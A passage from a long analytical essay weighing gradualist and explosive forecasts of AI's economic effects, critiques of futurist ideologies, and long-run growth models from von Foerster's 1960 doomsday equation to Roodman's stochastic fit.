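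The limit on invention is the most disputed of the four. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one, because developers need the experience. The commentary also raises the objection that an AI might become superb at one kind of work, such as programming, and in doing so acquire general skills that let it master other fields with little feedback. If so, invention could speed up, but the limits on the later stages would remain.

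Electrification is the model case of gradual change. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, recounts the economist Paul David's finding that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo, which dates from the 1870s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and owners who merely swapped the engine for a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, skills and ways of running a business.

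Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* gives some of David's figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. The gains came in the 1920s, when productivity growth rose by five percentage points. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found a similar delay with steam power, which raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

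These cases support the claim that powerful technologies take decades to yield their benefits. But David's figures also show a large burst of growth after the delay, so a gradualist who cites electrification as evidence should expect one from AI too.

### Having a tool and using it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can now give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. A 2024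 survey that Narayanan cites in his slides found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Those figures are old for a new technology. In November 2025, about 18 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, and by July 2026 the share had reached 22 percent. If it kept rising by half a point a month, it would pass 50 percent in early 2031. That would be much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but the comparison overstates the difference, because a firm that drafts an occasional letter with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

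Software is a better place to look for large effects, because programmers took up AI early and their product needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it, and AI has evidently sped up these jobs much less so far.

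A rise of 30 percent is still large, since American output per person takes about sixteen years to grow that much. The gap between coding and releases could also narrow if software firms reorganise as factories did in the 1920s.

Narayanan and Kapoor have added to their case since the first essay. *At a glance*, their list of their own writing, includes a June 2026 essay on why AI won't replace software engineers and an August essay on two attempts to use AI agents for open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers whose unpublished questions they worked on rejected both results. These two cases show where the agents fell short in the summer of 2026, but they are little evidence of how long those shortcomings will last.

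### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu quantifies the gradual view in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He treats the economy as a collection of tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of an economy to overall productivity. In this model, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

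To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu starts from a study that found AI could help with about 20 percent of American job tasks. Another study suggests that about 23 percent of these would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. His upper estimate of the gain in TFP over ten years is about 0.66 percent, which implies an average saving of about 14 percent on each automated task. He suspects that even this estimate is too high.

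MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2 percent a year. Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.05 percentage points a year to that. He expects a somewhat larger effect on GDP, a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Other economists have adopted the method. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two quantities with newer evidence, and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The multiplication is hard to fault, so the dispute is about its inputs. If AI affected half of all economic activity and halved its cost, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of 25 percent over ten years, or about 2.3 percent a year. That would more than double US productivity growth, although the theorem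 is reliable only for small changes.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates like this one consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They think forecasts differ so widely mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, and most economists don't. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. The largest omission is AI that speeds up research, which could raise growth repeatedly, whereas making a task cheaper raises output once. So 0.66 percent is a reasonable estimate of how the AI of 2023 would affect that year's economy, but a poor guide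 to the effects of better AI.

### Two hundred years as a sample

Roodman's first objection to the conventional forecast is that it relies on only two centuries of steady growth. Over the past 10,000 years, growth has sped up markedly at least twice, with farming and then with industry, and hardly anyone saw either change coming. Someone using the same method in England in 1700 would have seen centuries in which living standards barely rose, forecast more of the same, and ruled out the industrial revolution.

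He also argues that economists have no simple theory of why growth at the frontier has been so steady. Standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes it, for example by fixing the rate at which technology improves. If technology, capital and population all respond to the size of the economy, growth almost always speeds up or slows down. Jones's appeal to population is the most natural explanation, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while growth per person held up. A defender of Jones could reply that Americans also use ideas from abroad, and that a rising share of people went into research. But then growth was steady because several trends happened to offset one another, which can't be relied on to continue for another century.

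This weakens the default, but less than the example of 1700 suggests. A sceptic in 1700 who predicted no great change would have been wrong about the growth rate, but the same forecast would have been right in nearly every earlier century. The industrial revolution was also slow by the standards of today's debate. Crafts's finding about steam means that someone could have worked a whole lifetime after Watt's patent of 1769 and seen little effect on the national figures, so a forecaster that year who expected gradual change would have been right about the pace.

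### How much of the quarrel is about speed

The critics of *AI as Normal Technology* mostly accept that AI's effects have been gradual so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to concluding from this that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing models that make today's lists of obstacles irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would overcome the obstacles, since most of them lie outside the AI. They concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break of this kind.

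In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Its writers agreed that AI will spread slowly through the economy until "strong AGI" arrives. Both sides defined strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Both therefore predicted slow adoption in 2026, and neither the Census figures nor the gap between coding and releases can settle which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development.

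The two sides' forecasts are closer over a century. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, but they also think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do far more physical work than human muscles. In their view, people would still control the AI and decide what to use it for. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan compared the likely scale of the change to electricity or the industrial revolutions, and expected it to take "decades, not months or years". Even ordinary growth of 1.7 percent a year would make people in 2100 about three and a half times as rich as people are now.

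Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe what comes after the world they foresee. They write that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Their account of the coming decades therefore offers no forecast for digital minds or cities on Mars in 2100.

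## The case that these futures are science fiction presented as forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor stop forecasting at the point where they think the future can no longer be foreseen. Other critics say that people who describe digital minds and cities on Mars passed that point long ago and are presenting science fiction as forecast. These critics argue that the ideas came from novels and religious hopes, serve technology companies, and distract from present harm. They also argue that supporters extend exponential curves past physical and social limits, and that nobody can refute a claim about the far future in time for the answer to matter.

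Most of this case comes from four recent works. The first is *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, an admiring review by a physicist who works on the ethics of space settlement, sets out the book's argument. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) wrote about what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres think these movements share a hope that advanced technology will remake human beings and fill space with their descendants. *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, surveys what critics in many fields have said about AI speculation. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (2024), by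 Asher Kessler, criticises longtermism, the view that shaping the distant future is among our most important moral duties.

| Critic | Central claim | Evidence | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | Hopes of endless growth through AI and space rest on bad extrapolation | Physical limits to growth, and statements by technology billionaires | Method |
| Gebru and Torres | Ideologies descended from eugenics drive the race to build AGI | Writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics | Origin and function |
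| Grba | AI speculation mixes fiction, religion and business, and can't support policy | Other writers' criticism, with no new data | All four |
| Kessler | Longtermism makes the future outweigh the past and people now alive | Quotations from longtermist philosophers, and funding ties | Function |

### Where the ideas came from

The critics are largely right about the history. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI from Jack Good, a wartime codebreaker who described self-improving machines in the 1960s, to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. In the late 1990s, several people who later shaped the debate belonged to a mailing list for "extropians", who hoped to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a friendly account, describes the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. The list's members included Anders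 Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the Fermi paradox that Karnofsky relies on.

Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls this vision of the future a secular religion. In this account, atheists who missed the hope religion had offered invented a heaven that people could build themselves. It promises eternal life, and those who die too soon can have the company Alcor freeze their bodies for later resurrection. A superintelligent AI takes the place of God. Some believers make the comparison themselves. Ben Goertzel, who named artificial general intelligence, wrote that future technology would achieve "most of the promises of religions" by scientific means.

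Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. This answers only part of Torres's comparison, which also includes immortality and an all-knowing being. But something can resemble a miracle and still be possible, as when surgeons restore sight to people blinded by cataracts.

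An idea's appearance in fiction doesn't show that it is false, either. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs", three decades before anyone built one. The rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard read stories of space travel when they were young. Wells also wrote about two travellers who reach the Moon using a material that blocks gravity, which nobody has ever found. A reader in 1914 would have had to look at the physics, rather than the novels, to tell which of Wells's inventions would become real. Experiments had already shown that radium gives out a great deal of energy, but none had shown anything that blocks gravity.

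Grba borrows a test from another critic for separating argument from faith, which is to replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and see whether the meaning changes. The sentence "superintelligence will end disease" means the same after the swap, but Karnofsky's argument does not, because he gives a particular reason to expect rapid progress, that an AI able to do research could take over the work of inventing. That reason may be wrong, but a critic has to show why.

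The origin of a belief matters more when we decide how much weight to give other people's agreement. If members of a group would have believed in digital minds whatever the evidence, because they grew up on stories about them, then the number of believers is no evidence beyond their arguments. This is another reason to be careful with surveys of specialists, such as Caviola and Saad's.

A scenario's origin in fiction can also explain why people discuss it and ignore others. Grba argues that popular fiction makes some ideas standard and crowds out the alternatives. Karnofsky's list of possible futures may be an example. He sorts them by whether humanity fills the galaxy soon, later or never. "Never" includes both nuclear extinction and a peaceful, prosperous Earth whose people see no reason to leave. Someone who hadn't started from space travel would probably have put those two futures in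 different groups.

Anuja Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that transhumanism was first developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Torres's main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also quote prominent present-day figures to show that discriminatory attitudes persist. On DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they connect these attitudes with AI systems that harm marginalised groups. If they are right, we have good reason to ask who would have a place in the futures these people want, and who would decide. But the ancestry of transhumanism is not evidence of whether, or when, a computer could run a mind.

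The argument from ancestry also treats people who disagree sharply as a single movement. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". This includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that the label reveals assumptions the two men share, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also warns that AGI's sceptics risk portraying their target as more uniform than it is.

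### Who gains from the forecast

When a dentist who earns money from fillings tells a patient that she needs one, the patient has a good reason to ask for an X-ray or a second opinion. But the dentist's income doesn't affect whether the tooth is decayed.

AI companies have a commercial interest in promoting AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Warnings about AGI can also serve a company's interests. Grba notes that leading developers speak of AGI's dangers and then argue that only prominent companies with strong internal rules should have a licence to build it. Such licensing would keep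 out their competitors. Gebru and Torres add that a company can present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while it releases unsafe products.

Torres accepts that Google and Microsoft want profits, but argues that the ideologies are just as important in explaining why anyone is trying to build AGI. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and also co-founded two institutes concerned with threats to humanity's survival. This evidence suggests that many of the people involved believe what they say, which is hard to reconcile with Gopnik's remark, though both accounts could be true of different people. In either case, people's motives don't determine whether their forecasts are right.

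Critics of these forecasts also have interests. Becker has a book to sell, and researchers who study the present harms of AI gain funding and attention if the public worries less about distant ones. It is more useful to check what forecasters say when they could be penalized for a false statement. Musk's old date of 2050 for a city on Mars, for instance, didn't appear in SpaceX's share prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits.

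The claim about distraction needs a different kind of evidence. Gebru and Torres list harms they think the race to AGI is already causing, including heavy energy use, datasets too large for anyone to check, and exploitation of workers. In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna advises readers who hear a promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to hide.

Kessler thinks longtermism changes whose lives count. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. He also quotes Bostrom, who called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples" in the history of life. Kessler argues that older believers in progress looked to history for proof that life was getting better, while longtermists look to projections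 of the future and so lose sight of how slavery and conquest made some places rich. He proposes recovering neglected histories, such as that of the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where enslaved people produced wealth that went to an Oxford college.

This is a serious objection to a moral theory, but Kessler doesn't test the forecasts, and his contrast fits them poorly because Karnofsky and Roodman base their expectations on thousands of years of economic history. Someone can accept their reading of that history and still think a living person in Barbados matters more than any number of possible people in space.

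Kessler also cites the $480 million that Open Philanthropy has distributed to causes it labels longtermist. Grba puts the organisation's grants for research on AI risk at about $413 million between 2012 and 2024, or roughly $34 million a year. These figures show that donors take the forecasts seriously, but not what they would otherwise have funded. Brennan says that large funders of this kind usually support work for people alive today as well as for future generations.

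Brennan's better reply is to the charge that longtermists neglect climate change. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that anyone who accepts that figure and cares greatly about future generations should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one, because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction. So the two sides disagree mainly about facts. Work on AI risk is a distraction that wastes money and talent if AI couldn't kill everyone within thirty years, but not if it could. Critics therefore can't use the charge of distraction to show that the forecast is false, because the charge holds only if the forecast is wrong.

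Karnofsky says in his defence that he doesn't advocate expansion into space, and asks only that people be serious about the stakes. This answers critics who think he is describing a paradise he longs for. It is a weaker answer to critics who worry about the effects of his forecast, since companies can use the forecast to raise money whatever he intended. Asking people to be serious about the stakes also means asking for some of the attention and money that other problems need.

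### Continuing curves past their limits

Becker says the one thing we know about exponential growth is that it ends. Karnofsky would agree, since he reaches the same conclusion in his calculation about the atoms in the galaxy. Neither Becker's rule nor that calculation shows when or how growth will end.

The rule weakens a popular argument for space settlement even more. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has said that staying on Earth would lead to a "stasis world" of population control and energy rationing. He hopes humanity will spread into space and grow to a trillion people. But if the population grew by 1 percent a year, roughly today's rate, eight billion people would become a trillion in about 485 years. Their descendants would then need to expand another hundredfold to avoid the same limits. Becker's reviewer adds that settlers would depend on recycling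 and closed ecosystems more than anyone on Earth does, so moving into space would not free them from having to live sustainably.

Bezos could reply that five more centuries of growth are worth having. That would give people a reason to want settlements, but it isn't evidence that they will build them.

Becker also accuses technologists of "humanities denial", a sometimes wilful ignorance of the arts and humanities. His reviewer had met the same attitude in space entrepreneurs. When she raised labour rights and environmental protection, they told her that these questions were less urgent than the engineering and could wait. Engineers who ignore what people will accept make worse forecasts as well as worse plans, because they overlook the strikes, lawsuits and elections that could stop a project after the rockets work.

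The charge about method is strong against anyone who extrapolates from rising computer speed to a date for copied human minds, because neuroscientists could have faster computers and still not know how to copy a brain. It also applies to forecasts of space settlement based on launch costs, which don't measure the physical and biological obstacles. The charge is weaker against Roodman, who already accepts that no economy can follow his curve to infinity. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the curve fits the past badly or that whatever drove past growth has stopped working.

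Grba makes a different objection, that AI forecasters often take for granted computationalism, the theory that the mind is a kind of computer. If the theory is right, a machine running the right program would have the abilities of a mind. Some scientists reject it because they think intelligence and consciousness depend on biology. Grba also complains that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how it would come to exist.

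These doubts matter a great deal for digital minds but less for the forecast that AI will do most human work, because a machine can do a job without thinking as a person does. Researchers can also measure what AI systems do without first settling what a mind is.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

Nobody alive today will find out whether our descendants fill the galaxy. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has criticized ethicists for discussing a merely possible future as though it were already on its way.

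The problem gets worse when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous future population. According to Kessler, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that 10^45 people could one day live in the Milky Way. Bostrom has written that it would be immensely valuable to reduce the risk to humanity's future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 10^20. Multiplying these gives 10^25 expected lives. If the population estimate were a trillion times too high, the answer would still be ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times Earth's current population. No evidence anyone could collect this century would bring the answer down to an ordinary size, and nobody could measure whether a project had reduced the risk by so little.

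Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on such calculations. Philosophers generally treat them as paradoxes to solve, and people who devote their careers to the dangers of AI usually do so because they expect powerful AI soon. They don't claim that a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it gives up the argument from astronomical numbers and relies instead on forecasts that could turn out wrong within a few decades.

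Those forecasts are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have agreed with the *AI 2027* writers on what would prove the gradual view wrong. But a forecast can still be hard to prove wrong if its terms are vague. *Unsocial Intelligence* reports that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, so a company could announce its arrival, or a sceptic deny it, without either being clearly wrong. Defining AGI as AI that has earned $100 billion in profit would make the claim checkable, though profit is an odd measure of intelligence.

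Grba's deeper objection applies even to forecasts with a date and a clear definition. He argues that the arrival of AGI or superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate a prediction of it from how often similar things have happened. He cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's work on forecasting as evidence that even the best forecasters do no better than guessing when they predict three to five years ahead.

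This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise probability for 2100, but it applies just as much to people who expect nothing unusual. A forecast of steady growth until 2100 also extends far beyond five years, and nobody can check it in time either. Grba calls speculative AI "utterly frivolous", but if nobody can calibrate the probability of an unprecedented event, he has no basis for calling it very unlikely.

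## What ten thousand years of growth data can show

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The equation gives an infinite population on the date in the title, and they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

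The predicted date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Yet the curve that Karnofsky cites as evidence of accelerating growth derives from the equation behind that prediction, fitted to economic output instead of population.

### How an equation reaches infinity

Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. But von Foerster thought a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one, because people can talk, cooperate and copy one another's inventions. This is an early version of the ideas feedback loop, in which more people find more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people.

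In the notation Roodman uses, growth of this kind follows the equation

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, t is time and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B, so B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, it is superexponential.

To find y at a given time, we put the y terms on one side and integrate. With a starting size of y0, this gives

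y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls steadily over time and reaches zero at t = y0^(−B)/(sB). Since B is positive, y^(−B) approaches zero only as y grows without limit, so y becomes infinite at that moment, which is the finite-time singularity.

If y0 is 1, s is 0.01 and B is 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t/100). The quantity reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75, 8 after 87.5, and infinity after 100. Its growth rate rises from 1 percent a year at the start to 8 percent by the third doubling. Lowering B to 0.5 delays the singularity to year 200, and a smaller B delays it further, but it still occurs for any B above zero.

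### The doomsday equation against the record

Von Foerster and his students estimated a B of about 1.01. Their fitted equation was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population in year t. In other words, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. At the start of 2020 there were 6.87 years left, so the equation gives 26.6 billion people. The real figure was just under 8 billion. By 2025 the equation was giving 131 billion, as NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) reported.

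For three decades, though, the equation did very well. Umpleby's website lists later papers titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The mathematician Brad Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It started to fall behind around then.

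Growth rates could have revealed the equation's failure more than ten years before population totals did. The equation implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.7 percent for 1968. The actual rate that year was 2.1 percent, the all-time peak according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), so the population was pulling ahead of the curve. Growth then slowed, while the equation predicted that it would speed up. From about 1980 the predicted rate was higher than any the world had ever recorded, and by 1994 it was 3 percent. The population stayed near the curve through the 1980s only because of its earlier lead.

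Von Foerster's prediction failed because higher output stopped leading to population growth. Through most of history, people lived close to subsistence, and better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep eventually fed more children. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the change to easier access to contraception, more education and employment for women, and the move to cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it was ending.

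The past data didn't fix the date very firmly, either. The paper gave a margin of error of only 5.5 years either way, based on two thousand years of rough estimates. But the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* moves doomsday to about 2100, changes the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, and still gets a reasonable fit by eye. The equation also fails when run backwards, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

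### A joke with a serious purpose

The exact day was a joke. Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper's prediction was conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia.

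The article became a sensation, according to historian Alan MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never revealed the trick. MacEachern found in von Foerster's archive that he and his co-authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then changed this to the funnier "be squeezed". Von Foerster was also a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He thought people were clever enough to escape famine and disease, so nothing external would stop population growth and they would have to stop it themselves. The paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

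The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors had imagined some kind of control mechanism, perhaps with heavy taxes on large families. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Newsweek ran Gibbs's report on the day itself, under a headline saying that the scientists had got it all wrong. NDTV told readers there was no scientific reason to expect the world to end that day. Several outlets noted that governments now worry more about falling birth rates than about crowding. Newsweek's headline is harsh, since the forecast was conditional, but plenty of readers missed the condition at the time. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for decades, usually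 at face value.

### From people to output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of economic growth on the feedback loop and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. In his model, better technology raises output, and the population grows until living standards fall back towards subsistence. The larger population then has more people who might invent something. Kremer concluded that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which means a B of about 1.

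The loop speeds up because many people can use an idea at once. While one farmer uses a plough, her neighbour can't use it, but both can rotate their crops. Roodman illustrates the effect with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input that receives investment grows by the previous generation's output. Output depends on labour, capital and skills together, multiplied by technology. The table continues his example for one more generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

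| Generation | Output if technology never improves | Output if technology grows like the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 36 |
| Third | 8 | 1,764 |

Output doubles every generation without new technology, but with it, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Roodman finds that growth can accelerate in this way even if ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more searching for them.

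Von Foerster's equation failed when birth rates fell, but this one doesn't necessarily fail, since an economy can invest in research and education without producing more people. Hanson and Roodman therefore fitted their models to gross world product (GWP). For most of the period, this differs little from using population, because there were no national accounts and GWP has to be estimated from population figures. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400, a standard guess at the yearly cost of bare subsistence. Before about 1800, growth in GWP is mostly growth in population, so any error in the population figures carries over.

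### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubted that a single smooth curve was the right description of long-run growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats the world economy as a combination of sectors that each grow at a constant rate. A new, fast-growing sector is at first too small to affect the total, but it eventually becomes larger than the old one and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

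| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The hunting mode had no economy before it, so Hanson compares its growth with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

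If a fourth mode sped growth up as much as one of the earlier transitions did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He thinks such a change could come within a century. He doesn't say what would cause it, but suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or some key technology becomes cheap enough.

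The precision comes largely from Hanson's choice of model. He also fitted a simpler version with four modes, which matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7. That version puts the next doubling time anywhere between about three weeks and four years. Both versions extrapolate from only three or four speed-ups, one of which involves the size of animal brains.

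Growth since Hanson wrote has not supported his preferred version of the model. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, compared with 6.3 years in the model. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the shift from farming to industry was long and gradual, and still under way. If so, the next doubling should have been quicker, but it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### Roodman's random histories

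Von Foerster's curve is smooth, but real history includes shocks such as the Black Death and two world wars. Roodman wanted a model that allowed for them, partly because he hoped it would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. In his version, the growth rate still depends on the size of the economy, but chance also pushes that rate up or down at every moment. A plague or a lucky invention then affects all later growth.

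He fitted the model to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time the economy doubles. If the model has the right form and the data are sound, the standard error is small enough to rule out a B of zero.

Roodman then ran the model forward from 10,000 BC many times. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of the first twenty runs, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. Runs that started from the actual economy of 2019 varied much less. In these runs, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

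That last figure is the chance of avoiding infinity if the equation holds forever, not a forecast. Roodman says his calculation leaves out any doubt about whether the equation has the right form. To test the form, he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and checked where the next real value fell among the model's predictions. If the model were right, the real values would be scattered evenly through the predicted range. Instead, the economy of 1820 was larger than about 95 percent of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low. Nineteenth-century growth was apparently a sharper break with the past than the model allows, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

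The check on growth rates that exposed the doomsday equation also applies to Roodman's fitted line, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037. To get there from $74 trillion in 2019, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 11 percent a year. On that path, growth should already exceed 8 percent by 2026, more than twice its average between 2000 and 2019. Random shocks could explain a few slow decades, but that explanation becomes less plausible the longer growth stays at its usual pace.

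Roodman's model still reached infinity after he added random shocks, but he doesn't believe that result. He thinks it marks the point where something the model ignores begins to matter. For example, people need time to adopt inventions, and a model that included this delay would produce enormous numbers but never an infinite one. The model also omits natural resources. When he added them to a simulation, growth took off, used up the resources and collapsed. Finally, he notes that people change their behaviour when circumstances change, as they did by having fewer children.

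He therefore takes the result as a sign of instability. If the long pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks output could also plunge. This is a sensible way to read an impossible forecast, but it means dropping 2047 as a predicted date. The remaining claim, that growth tends to accelerate as the economy gets larger, depends on the early data.

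### How good the early data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed that evidence, including archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed. He concluded that most figures for premodern growth are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

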